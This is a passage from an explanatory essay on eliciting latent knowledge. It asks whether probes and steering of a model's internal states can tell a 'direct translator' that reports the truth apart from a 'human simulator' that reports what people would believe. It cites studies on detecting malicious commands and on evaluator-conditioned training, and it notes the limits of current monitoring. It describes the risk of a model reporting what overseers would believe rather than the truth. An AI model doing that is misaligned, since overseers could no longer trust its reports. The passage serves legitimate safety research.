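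A different test of use might work better. Suppose a model is writing a story in which a man approaches a bridge that looks sound but is cracked. A signal is probably about the bridge if changing it determines whether the bridge collapses, and more likely about the man's belief if changing it determines only whether he steps onto the bridge. Because this test needs no correct label for a disputed case, use is the most promising of the four criteria for separating T from B. But current interventions are weak. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along various directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain slightly increased its preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction can therefore be an excellent classifier even if the model doesn't use it to get facts right.

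### Cases that nobody can check

None of these experiments covers a case like the perfectly hidden theft. To score a probe on a claim about the world, researchers need to know whether the claim is true. The blog posts come closest, since the annotators couldn't tell who had written them, but the authors could. The experiments on internal states avoid human judgment of the outcome only because an instrument can record it.

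Researchers can hide the answers from the training process and reveal them for the test. Canavan and colleagues did this with computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from these commands had an AUROC above 0.75 at recognising malicious ones. A probe trained only on whether one number is larger than another reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. This gives some hope that easy labels can be enough, because comparing numbers has no obvious connection to recognising malicious commands. But people can recognise malicious commands too, so a probe for what people would conclude might have done just as well.

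We also cannot rely on a method's scores to show when it is being applied to statements it cannot judge. In the same study, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. An ideal method would have given the opinions scores in the middle of its scale, but the methods' scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, such a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

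*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator, and proposes a way to address the gap between checkable and uncheckable cases. Developers would train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it which kind it faces, and then ask it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The vault's designers could train on B, B₁ and B₂ in this way. But the training cases again don't determine whether the model would continue the series to T or to the belief of a slightly better-informed human.

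A faked image that eventually ends would allow a fairer test. Researchers could record a probe's answer while the image still fooled everyone, then score it once the empty pedestal appeared. If the fake never ended, they would have nothing to score the answer against.
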